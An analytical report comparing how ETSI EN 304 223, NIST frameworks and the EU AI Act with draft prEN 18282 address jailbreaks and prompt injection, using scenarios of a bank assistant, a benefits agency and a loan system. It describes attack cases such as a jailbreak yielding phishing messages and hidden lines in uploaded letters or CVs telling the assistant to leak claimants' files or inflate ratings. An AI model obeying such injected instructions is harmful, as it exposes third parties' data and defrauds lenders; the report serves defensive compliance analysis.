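Suppose the bank's supplier builds its assistant on another company's model. Before launch, its testers find a jailbreak that produces a phishing message in 30 of 100 attempts. The supplier adds a filter that reduces this to 12 in 100, then launches the assistant. If attempts are independent, a customer who tries the jailbreak ten times still has about a 72% chance that it works at least once.

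In ETSI's terms, the supplier is a developer because it has created or adapted an AI system. The bank is a system operator, and its customers are end-users. The strangers who receive the phishing message are probably "affected entities", a group that can include people who have never used the system. The standard's only provision for them is a recommendation that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident.

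The supplier and the bank can meet most of the relevant requirements with documents:

| Provision | Who must meet it | What they could show | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks | Both | A design document covering refusal training and filters | Arguable (see below) |
| 5.1.3-1: analyse threats, manage risks | Both | A threat model that lists the jailbreak and the new filter | No analysis |
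| 5.1.3-1.3: apply controls | Bank | A record of the controls, their cost and the risk the bank accepts | No controls for a risk it identified |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | Both | A notice to the bank, and a general warning to customers | Silence |
| 5.2.2-4: disclosure policy | Both | A web page with a reporting address | No published policy |
| 5.2.2-5: incident and recovery plans | Both | The plans, and a record of a rehearsal | Plans that nobody has tested |
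| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2: testing | Supplier, then bank | Test reports, including the 12% result | No test before release |
| 5.4.1-1: patches "where possible" | Both | The filter, and a record of its delivery | Withholding a workable fix |

The test report satisfies the testing provisions whether the attack succeeds 12%, 30% or 90% of the time. The success rate matters mainly for provision 5.1.2-2, where an assessor could reasonably hold that a system that fails one time in eight does not withstand the attack. The supplier would answer that it designed the assistant to resist, that the filter more than halved the success rate, and that the standard allows for some remaining risk. The text does not settle the dispute, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

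Under Provision 5.4.1-1, the assessor could also argue that a patch was "possible" if the supplier had rejected a stricter filter that would have brought the rate down to 2%, because it would also have blocked many honest customers asking about fraud. The provision on cost and risk tolerance doesn't help the supplier much, because it applies to operators and not to developers. The bank could invoke it for its own choice of controls.

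The supplier might also object that a phishing message is not a security matter. This objection is weak, though the standard itself does not specify whether misuse is in scope. ETSI's guide places misuse of AI systems, including their use to help conduct cyber attacks, outside its scope. But it also states that its security measures are expected to reduce misuse, and it repeatedly lists jailbreaking as a threat to test for or plan against.

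Concealment would be the easiest failure to prove. If the supplier knew about the jailbreak, couldn't fix it and didn't tell the bank, it has broken a mandatory provision (a "shall"), and its own test report is the evidence. This is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 for buyers, who are otherwise likely to learn of a jailbreak from news reports.

The same rule also favours suppliers that don't look for jailbreaks. A second supplier might test its access controls and software interfaces but never try to jailbreak its assistant. It would have a security test to show, a threat model covering the three attacks in ETSI's list, and no known unresolved jailbreaks to report. Its assistant may be far easier to jailbreak than the first supplier's, yet an assessor would find less to question in its files. To fail it, the assessor would have to argue that any adequate threat analysis of a chatbot includes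 jailbreaks. That argument is sound, but the provisions don't state it.

### What the guide adds

ETSI published the guide in May 2025 to accompany the technical specification, and EN 304 223 refers readers to it for examples. The guide goes through the provisions one at a time and suggests measures for four cases: a chatbot built on somebody else's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that releases a model openly.

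The guide is much more explicit about prompt attacks than the standard. It defines prompt injection as using prompts to exploit a model's weaknesses and produce "unintended or harmful outputs", which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. For the company with its own large model, it suggests the following:

- designing in safety measures to prevent jailbreaking, and covering it in the threat model;
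- red teaming the model against jailbreaks before release, with outside testers;
- simulating attempts to get past the guardrails, then improving the filters;
- setting alerts for sudden spikes in jailbreaking attempts;
- planning to restrict access or switch to a backup model if a jailbreak gets out of hand.

A supplier that did all this would have a serious programme against jailbreaks, though still no target to reach.

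For the chatbot builder, the guide discusses jailbreaking in the incident plan, which should include isolating malicious queries and updating input checks. The builder's security tests concentrate on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, particularly instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. The guide also suggests automated tests to confirm that the guardrails still work when the builder moves to a new major version of the underlying model. This division of labour is reasonable up to a point, since the model's developer controls its refusal training. But the bank's supplier writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and connects the tools, and any of these can make a jailbreak easier or its consequences worse in ways that tests on the bare model would miss.

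The guide is a technical report, and none of its advice is binding. Its examples are not exhaustive, and a supplier can meet the provisions in other ways. Its scope also excludes how to verify conformity with each provision.

### The assessment method

EN 304 223 leaves "conformance assessment" to another document, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development, and its publication since then is unconfirmed. It is therefore also unknown whether the document will specify tests for prompt attacks or set pass marks.

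ETSI's work on consumer devices gives some idea of what to expect from TS 104 216. Its baseline standard for internet-connected products, such as cameras and smart speakers, has a companion specification, TS 103 701, which sets out how to assess products against it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office considers that this method makes test results comparable. If TS 104 216 made AI test results comparable too, two assessors examining the bank's assistant would at least run similar tests.

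However, jailbreaks are harder to assess than the flaws the device standard addresses, such as the Forum's example of an easily guessable password. An assessor can look at how a camera sets its password and reach a definite answer, which will still be right next year if the camera doesn't change. Whether a chatbot withstands jailbreaks depends on who attacks it, for how long and with which methods, and the answer can quickly go out of date. A useful specification would have to set at least the attacker's time and access, and the acceptable success rate. Without these, TS 104 216 could standardise the paperwork without clarifying what "withstand" means.

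### Legal standing and take-up in 2026

No company has to follow EN 304 223 unless a contract or some other rule requires it. Its status as a European Standard mainly creates duties for national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Several countries adopted it early. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Slovenia followed in January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), and the AI Standards Hub lists a Spanish endorsement from the same month. Serbia published its edition on 31 March, according to ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

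Complying with EN 304 223 doesn't give a supplier a presumption of conformity with EU law. The catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under related directives or regulations for the standard. According to the standard, its developers and operators can also be "providers" and "deployers" under the EU AI Act. This helps a company work out its roles, but a separate draft standard, prEN 18282, covers the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

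Publication by a national standards body shows only that EN 304 223 is available in that country. Evidence that companies use it is much harder to find. In January 2026, techUK reported that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to increase awareness and adoption of the standard, and that the government would soon update the UK Code to match. For now, a supplier's claim to follow EN 304 223 is most likely a self-declaration, and a buyer should ask who checked it and how.

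Buyers may matter more than regulators. Under 5.1.2-7, a developer or operator that works with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. If the bank adopted EN 304 223, it would have to examine its supplier, and the supplier would have to examine the company behind the model. The guide suggests asking each provider for evidence of compliance. This way, one large customer could spread the standard through several layers of suppliers, although each supplier might give its customer only a signed statement.

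### The case for naming outcomes and not techniques

ETSI did not require particular defences, such as an input filter or a certain kind of refusal training, and there are good reasons for this. The Future of Privacy Forum describes ETSI's device standard as focused on outcomes, which leaves manufacturers free to choose the solutions that suit their products. The case for leaving that choice open is stronger for AI, because defences become outdated so quickly. The formal approval of EN 304 223 alone took three months, and national bodies had most of another year to adopt it. If the standard had required a filter that looked strong when drafting began, the filter could be useless by the time the standard reached a buyer, and suppliers would still have to install it.

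A baseline also has to suit very different systems and developers. The provision on withstanding attacks applies to fraud detectors as well as chatbots, and a rule about refusal training would be irrelevant to a fraud detector. A small company may not be able to afford the same defences as a large laboratory. ETSI presents the standard as a consistent set of baseline protections for the whole AI supply chain, which it could hardly provide if it prescribed one architecture.

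This is a good reason not to list techniques, but it doesn't justify leaving the outcome undefined. A standard could require that skilled testers with a set number of hours succeed in no more than a stated share of attempts, and still let the supplier choose the defence. The threshold would be hard to choose and would need to vary with the possible harm, since a bank's chatbot and a model that could help someone make a pathogen shouldn't have the same one. ETSI could put the numbers in TS 104 216, which would be easier to revise than a European Standard.

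Most of EN 304 223 requires organisations to train staff, keep inventories, write plans and record decisions, rather than to achieve specific outcomes. The standard would be a real improvement for companies that do none of this, and several of these habits would help after a jailbreak, because someone would receive the report, find the relevant logs and know whom to warn. Whether the standard helps prevent jailbreaks from working depends mostly on provision 5.1.2-2 and on how an assessor interprets one verb in it.

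## NIST's frameworks and the security controls used by US federal agencies

Suppose a US federal agency that pays benefits wants the bank supplier's assistant to answer claimants' questions and read the documents they upload. Its security staff will find several voluntary publications from NIST and an older catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use, but no American equivalent of EN 304 223.

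The AI Risk Management Framework covers the risks of AI in general, and a companion profile, AI 600-1, applies it to generative AI. The Cyber AI Profile, still a draft, applies NIST's general cybersecurity guide to AI. SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security controls used by federal agencies, and NIST is writing overlays that tailor sets of these controls to AI.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it offers on jailbreaks and prompt injection | Who must follow it |
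|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final since January 2023 | A general outcome on security and resilience | Nobody |
| Generative AI profile, AI 600-1 | Final since July 2024 | Definitions of both, and suggested tests | Nobody |
| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Priorities and considerations, without instructions | Nobody |
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Final since 2020, with later updates | Input checks, access limits and testing for software in general | Federal agencies, and cloud suppliers that want their business |
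| Overlays for AI | An outline for predictive AI only | Nothing yet for language models or agents | Nobody |

### The risk framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework two months after the release of ChatGPT. It lists outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The relevant outcome, Measure 2.7, is that an organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience. The security concerns the framework names include adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.

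AI 600-1 is much more specific. It defines jailbreaking as "manipulating prompts to circumvent output controls" and discusses it under dangerous, violent or hateful content. Direct and indirect prompt injection come under information security. An agency that gave its security office only the information security part could therefore overlook jailbreaks, although the suggested actions partly make up for this:

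- **MS-2.6-006** suggests verifying that the system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal use, including cyber attacks.
- **MS-2.6-007** suggests regularly evaluating how vulnerable the system is to "possible circumvention of safety measures".
- **MS-2.7-007** suggests red teaming against prompt injection, and against use of the system to attack others, for example with better phishing messages.
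- **MS-2.7-008** suggests verifying that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, has not compromised safety and security controls.
- **GV-1.3-002** suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and using them to decide whether to deploy.

A supplier that took all five actions would have attacked its assistant and compared the results with a pass mark, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 304 223 requires. But the actions are all optional, and the supplier would choose the pass mark.

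### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, lists the outcomes of a good security programme under six functions, from governing to recovering from an incident. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI. This preliminary draft, dated 16 December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

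For each outcome, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 and discusses what is different about AI. Where nothing is different, it uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", according to Farmer and Abutouq in *Cybersecurity Insight*. The law firm Covington points out in *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the draft gives no specific instructions for achieving the outcomes and refers readers to other documents. A security team could use the draft to decide that attacks on an AI assistant deserve attention this year, but would have to look elsewhere for a way to test for them.

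The profile's three areas also separate the jailbreaking of an AI system from the use of its output to attack someone else. In September 2025, when NIST was planning the profile, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) listed adversarial attacks among the challenges of securing an organisation's own AI, and targeted phishing among the AI-enabled threats from outside. If a claimant jailbreaks the agency's assistant into writing a phishing message, the agency has failed to secure its own AI, and whoever receives the message has to thwart an AI-enabled attack.

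NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST wrote the essay for an April working session on changing the profile's contents. A session in May covered the profile's usability. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026.

### How input validation stretches to cover prompts

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards for any information system. An agency rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, starts from the matching baseline of controls and adjusts it. Many controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how often to run a test. The catalogue covers both the strength of a safeguard and how much confidence the agency can have in it. These can differ greatly for a jailbreak filter, which a supplier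 may install in an afternoon but need weeks of test attacks to evaluate.

The catalogue has no control for prompts, so the agency has to adapt one. The closest is SI-10, Information Input Validation, which is in the moderate and high baselines. It requires an organisation to check the validity of the inputs it specifies. The agency might apply it to the assistant as follows:

1. It fills in the blank by naming the inputs, here the messages that claimants type and the documents they upload.

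2. It defines what makes an input valid. NIST's explanation of the control mentions character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. If a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, for example, the software should reject "387" and "abc". This works perfectly well for a claim number.

3. It tries to do the same for a chat message. It can limit the length, reject strange characters and accept only certain file types, but a jailbreak in ordinary English passes all these checks. Nobody can list the acceptable questions in advance, and a question about how people forge payslips could come from a fraudster or from an employer who has received a suspicious one.

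4. It replaces the definition with a judgement. A filter, often another model, estimates whether each message is an attack. "Valid" now means that the filter didn't object.

5. An assessor checks the result. The companion guide, SP 800-53A, has assessors examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms to determine whether the system checks the inputs the agency named. A filter that runs on every message can satisfy this, and SI-10 sets no limit on how many attacks it may miss.

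The fourth step changes the kind of assurance the control provides. A check that a number lies between 1 and 100 does not require a trade-off between missing attacks and blocking honest messages, but the filter does. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them attacks, and the filter catches 95% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1% of honest messages. Each day it will miss five attacks and block 999 messages from honest claimants. A stricter filter would miss fewer attacks but block more honest messages.

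SI-10(6), an optional enhancement to SI-10, requires the organisation to prevent untrusted data injections. NIST's explanation suggests an interface that separates data from code, which worked for SQL injection, but language models have no reliable equivalent. Another enhancement, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An internal tool that reads only the agency's own manuals could meet it, but a public assistant has to accept text from strangers.

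The same problem affects outputs. SI-15 requires an organisation to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. This is easier for a payment calculator, whose output is fairly predictable, than for a language model, which people use partly because they can't write its answers in advance.

### Why least privilege works better

AC-6, Least Privilege, adapts much more easily. It allows users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter from a dishonest adviser, and a hidden line in the letter tells the assistant to send the adviser other claimants' files. The attack may work if the assistant's account can open every file and send email. But if the account can open only the current claimant's file and can't send anything, the assistant can't carry out the instruction even when the model tries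 to follow it.

The protection comes from ordinary software outside the model. A database checks the requested file against the account's permissions and denies access, however persuasive the letter was. An assessor can therefore log in as one claimant, request another's file through the assistant's account, and establish definitively whether access is blocked. The result should stay the same if the model is replaced, provided nobody changes the permissions.

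Even with least privilege, an attacker can do damage with the permissions the assistant needs. If claimants can use the assistant to change the bank account that receives their benefits, an attacker could use the hidden line to request the same change. The agency could require the claimant to confirm the new account on a separate screen, or have an employee approve it. As at the bank, least privilege also does little to prevent phishing messages.

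NIST has begun extending the least-privilege control to AI. Its January outline for the overlay on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) applies the control to "non-human identities", including AI agents (NIST, 2026). The outline also suggests that organisations give each service that trains, runs or monitors a model its own identity. An attacker who takes over one service then doesn't gain the permissions of the others.

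### The overlay project

An overlay adds, removes or modifies controls for a particular technology or setting, and can fill in their blanks. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 that proposed overlays for AI. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the paper mentions "potential misuse" among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. The five planned use cases are:

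- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Pillitteri and Vassilev described the first in September 2025 as covering internal users who summarise documents or analyse data, unlike the benefits agency's assistant, which serves claimants. An employee has less reason than an anonymous claimant to jailbreak such a tool. Pillitteri and Vassilev's list of generative AI risks includes prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources, but not jailbreaking.

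Jailbreaks may also fit the overlays poorly because these focus on the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users", according to NIST's main page for the project. A phishing message written for a claimant, for example, leaves the agency's information intact. The overlay for developers is more likely to address jailbreaks, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* suggests linking that overlay's controls to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models.

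The January 2026 outline shows how NIST builds an overlay. Its authors match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, set aside those that an organisation using the moderate baseline should already have, and tailor the rest. (The taxonomy itself is changing too: NIST (2026) published a new draft in November that focuses on attacks on agents.)

The outline gives sample text for eleven controls, and none of it changes what a control requires. Ten of the samples only add to the discussion that accompanies the control. The sample for RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in a blank by specifying scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. If NIST adopted similar wording for language models and the scans included attacks on the model, a supplier that replaced the model behind its assistant would have to test again.

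SA-15(01), on quality metrics, comes closest to setting a pass mark. The sample suggests benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and adds that organisations aren't expected to deploy models that fall short of the metrics they have set. An assessor could then compare a test result with a number, but the organisation would still choose the metric and the threshold, and resistance to known attacks is little evidence of resistance to new ones.

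The sample for SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, recommends parsing inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may catch a database command in a stream of sensor readings, but relying on the old analogy is risky for a chat assistant. A malicious instruction to an assistant can look like any other sentence, which would lead to the problem that David C described for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. NIST also proposes to include controls such as SI-10, SI-15 and penetration testing, but it has not yet explained how it would adapt them.

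As of 20 October 2026, NIST had not posted a draft for language models or agents on the project page. The only overlay text there was the January outline for predictive AI. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the overview and the predictive AI volume to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. It plans to finish all the volumes in 2027, if resources allow. Volume B will cover generative AI. Volume D, the last in the planned order, will cover agents, which can do more damage.

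On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In response, NIST announced in October that it had renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It left documents it had already issued unaltered. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules and contracts. The new name therefore does not change how well a system must resist attack, but buyers now have to search for guidance under both terms.

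### What a supplier can claim

NIST doesn't certify AI systems against any of these documents, so a supplier can't truthfully call its assistant "NIST-certified". Nor can it claim that the assistant meets the overlay for language models, which doesn't exist yet. It can say that it used AI 600-1, and a useful statement would list the actions it took, the date of each test and the attack success rate.

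FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, gives a supplier stronger evidence to cite. On the traditional route, the supplier documents how it meets a baseline of controls from SP 800-53, and an independent assessor tests them. An agency official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The supplier must keep monitoring the service and be reassessed each year. Since 2025, FedRAMP has also been developing a faster route, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence.

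An authorisation shows that somebody outside the company examined the service's security, including the permissions that could limit the damage from a prompt injection, but it doesn't show that anyone tried to jailbreak the model. The control for penetration testing, CA-8, leaves a blank for the systems or components to test, so testers can spend their time on the network and the login pages. A buyer can ask for the test plan to check whether it includes the assistant's prompts.

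A contract can make NIST's voluntary documents binding. If the benefits agency copies MS-2.7-007 into its contract, the supplier must red-team the assistant against prompt injection. The agency could also add requirements that NIST left out, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, outside testers, and a retest whenever the model changes. The Pentagon already uses a contract clause to extend FedRAMP's reach. Under that clause, contractors that keep certain sensitive information in an outside cloud must use a provider with security equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline.

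Courts and regulators may have a similar effect. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, expects in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A supplier might then have to explain after an incident why it did not follow voluntary guidance.

### Extending old controls while agencies buy AI

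NIST is extending SP 800-53 to AI because AI runs on ordinary computers and needs most of the same protection. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be "largely similar" to those for any other software, and point out that many organisations already know the catalogue and may be using it. NIST (2025) made a similar point when announcing their webinar, saying that organisations "don't have to start from scratch". Assessors also have an established way to check the catalogue's controls, whereas much of the existing guidance on AI security is too general to assess consistently.

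This is convincing for stolen passwords, exposed model files and excessive permissions, which probably account for much of what could go wrong at the benefits agency. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because the model's refusals come from training, and the catalogue has no control written for refusals. An overlay could add one, and NIST's outline invites suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

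Agencies are authorising AI services before the overlays exist. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, received FedRAMP authorisation at the high level in 2024, a year before NIST published its concept paper. FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services in August 2025, the month the paper came out. The officials who sign these authorisations must decide for themselves whether a prompt filter satisfies SI-10, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same product.

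Waiting until 2027 would also carry risk, since employees without an approved assistant may paste government documents into an unapproved one. An official can authorise a service with conditions, and AI 600-1 already suggests the relevant tests. The benefits agency could reasonably require a red-team report on the assistant as claimants will use it, narrow permissions for the assistant's account, and a date by which the supplier must repeat the tests.

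## The EU AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems and the draft standard prEN 18282

NIST's guidance becomes binding mostly through contracts. Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes security a legal duty, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI for recruitment, education and biometric identification, and AI in products such as medical devices. The bank's assistant only answers questions about accounts, so it probably isn't high-risk.

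The assistant becomes high-risk if the supplier extends it to assess loan applications in the EU, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Suppose applicants can chat with the assistant and upload documents, while the bank's loan officers give it instructions and read its assessments. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider, which must meet Article 15, and the bank is the deployer.

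### What Article 15(5) requires

The security duty is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit weaknesses in order to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

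- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data;
- model flaws, which the Act doesn't define.

The list doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis, interprets the list as non-exhaustive and places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. A jailbreak could also fit two of the listed items. It is evasion if a forbidden answer counts as a mistake, and it exploits a model flaw if that term includes weak refusals.

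The required level of resilience is vague. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while paragraph 5 only requires them to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, since a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. The Act also accepts some remaining risk and takes the state of the art into account. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't prove a breach, and the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats the adequacy of a system's protections as something to assess in context, not as a yes-or-no check. A provider that misjudges whether its protections are adequate risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

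The duty applies to the whole system. Nolte and colleagues conclude that each component needs its own assessment, so the supplier can't rely only on a red-team report from the model's developer. The supplier also has to assess its filters, the software that reads uploaded documents and the connection to the bank's records.

### Is a customer an "unauthorised third party"?

Article 15(5) protects against a particular kind of attacker, and the person who jailbreaks a system is often someone with permission to use it. Three people might attack the loan system:

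| Attacker | What they do | An "unauthorised third party"? |
|---|---|---|
| A broker | Hides a line in a supporting letter that tells the system to rate the applicant highly | Yes, on any plausible reading |
| An applicant | Jailbreaks the system through the chat window | Disputed, because the bank invited her to use the chat |
| A loan officer | Gets the system to score applicants by nationality, which the supplier set it to refuse | Probably not, because he works for the deployer |

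On a narrow reading, only the broker is an unauthorised third party. "Unauthorised" usually describes someone who lacks permission to use a system, and the applicant has permission. If legislators had meant to cover everyone, they could have left out "by unauthorised third parties".

Even under the narrow reading, the supplier must still deal with users, because Article 9 requires it to manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". People have jailbroken chatbots for years, so further attempts are easy to foresee. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this division. Its compliance checklist, written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lists "unusual use patterns by authorized persons" under Article 15(4), on errors and faults.

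On a broad reading, authorisation covers particular acts, not everything a person does once she has access. An employee with a valid login still acts without authorisation when she opens files she has no right to see. Similarly, the bank authorised the applicant to ask about her loan, not to override the system's rules.

The list of attacks supports the broad reading. A paying customer is well placed to extract information about a model by sending it many ordinary queries. If paragraph 5 excluded people who have permission to use the system, it would also exclude many confidentiality attacks. Paragraph 4 also fits jailbreaks poorly, since Nolte and colleagues interpret it as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones.

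Even the broker has some permission, because the bank accepts supporting letters. In their questions on paragraph 5, Punzi and colleagues include a similar case called "white-fonting", in which a job applicant hides instructions in white text on the white background of a CV. The employer invited the CV but not the instructions. If the job applicant counts as unauthorised despite that invitation, a loan applicant who types her instructions openly probably should too.

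*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to bypass a system's safeguards. It gives no argument for this interpretation, and listing users separately suggests that they are not third parties.

The broad reading seems stronger for the applicant, who belongs to neither company, than for the loan officer, who acts under the bank's authority and so is hardly a third party. The loan officer's jailbreak would fall under the supplier's duty to manage foreseeable misuse and the bank's duty to follow the system's instructions for use. Courts have had little chance to settle the question because the security duty doesn't apply yet.

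How much the supplier must do depends on whether an applicant who jailbreaks the system counts as an "unauthorised third party". If so, Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient against the attempt. Article 9 covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it lets the supplier balance its measures against one another. A cautious supplier would include the jailbreak in its files for both articles, while a less cautious one could leave it out of its security tests by arguing that the applicant is not an unauthorised third party.

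### How a harmonised standard makes the duty checkable

An assessor can't check "resilient" or "appropriate" directly. The Act leaves the details of what these words require to harmonised standards, which the Commission requested from CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their joint committee drafts a standard, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite the published text in the Official Journal. Citation triggers the presumption of conformity. An assessor can then check clause by clause whether the provider listed its threats, ran the tests and recorded the results.

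A provider can show compliance another way, but it must then persuade the authorities that its own interpretation of "appropriate" is right. The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. In October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard concerns quality management, so following it does not create a presumption that a provider meets the Act's requirements on attacks.

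The draft standard prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, is the candidate for Article 15(5). Its free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions in clause 3. The measures and tests are in clauses 4 to 12, but the sample provides only the contents list for those clauses and the annexes, so the public can judge them only by their headings and length. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

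### What prEN 18282 says about prompts

Unlike EN 304 223, the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. It describes them as attacks that use instructions to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". It does not define jailbreaking, but most jailbreaks of the loan system would meet the definition of direct prompt injection.

Two other definitions in the draft also help to cover jailbreaking. The draft defines evasion broadly, as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. It defines a model flaw as an exploitable weakness that can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", which fairly describes a model that applicants can persuade to break its rules. The definition of an adversarial example is less useful because it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, and a jailbreak may take a long conversation.

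The draft is inconsistent about who counts as an attacker. Its introduction repeats the Act's phrase "unauthorized third parties", but its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase from one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles). An applicant who jailbreaks the system is arguably malicious even if she is authorised to use it. The draft also counts "unauthorized use of an asset" as an attack, and its notes on direct prompt injection refer to "user-provided inputs". Users typically carry out direct prompt injection, so it would be odd for the standard to define it as an attack but exclude users as attackers.

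The headings of clauses 5 to 12 set out a sequence. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. Clause 10, on measures, has separate parts for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each part has five headings, taken from the verbs in Article 15(5). For the broker's letter, the supplier might fill them in as follows:

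| Heading | What the supplier might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Strip hidden text from uploaded documents |
| Detect | Flag a document if removing one line sharply changes the assessment |
| Respond | Suspend the application and send it to a loan officer |
| Resolve | Correct any affected assessments and fix the document reader |
| Control | Give the system no power to approve a loan by itself |

Threats to generative AI, including language models, share a single clause, 10.6, which has no subheadings. In the contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the five other parts take up about eleven pages. Clause 10.6 starts on the same page as clause 11, so it must be shorter than a page.

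A short clause could still be effective if it required providers to apply the measures for evasion and model flaws to prompts. But it leaves little room to address problems particular to language models, such as attacks spread over a long conversation. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly criticizes the list in Article 15(5) itself for concentrating on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, when someone who misuses an agent may combine many harmless-looking actions into a harmful plan.

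### Testing and acceptance criteria

Clause 11 could make the draft more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 304 223. It has headings for adversarial testing, red-team testing, the lifecycle events that trigger tests, and acceptance criteria (the results a system must achieve to pass). No heading mentions independent testers.

Clause 11.5.4 covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. Testers who see only the loan system's answers are in the same position as an applicant, but if they also have the system prompt, they can tailor attacks to its wording. Suppose they succeed in 2% of attempts without the prompt and 15% with it. A supplier that reported only the 2% would understate the risk, because the prompt may leak. The draft lists the extraction of system prompts among confidentiality attacks.

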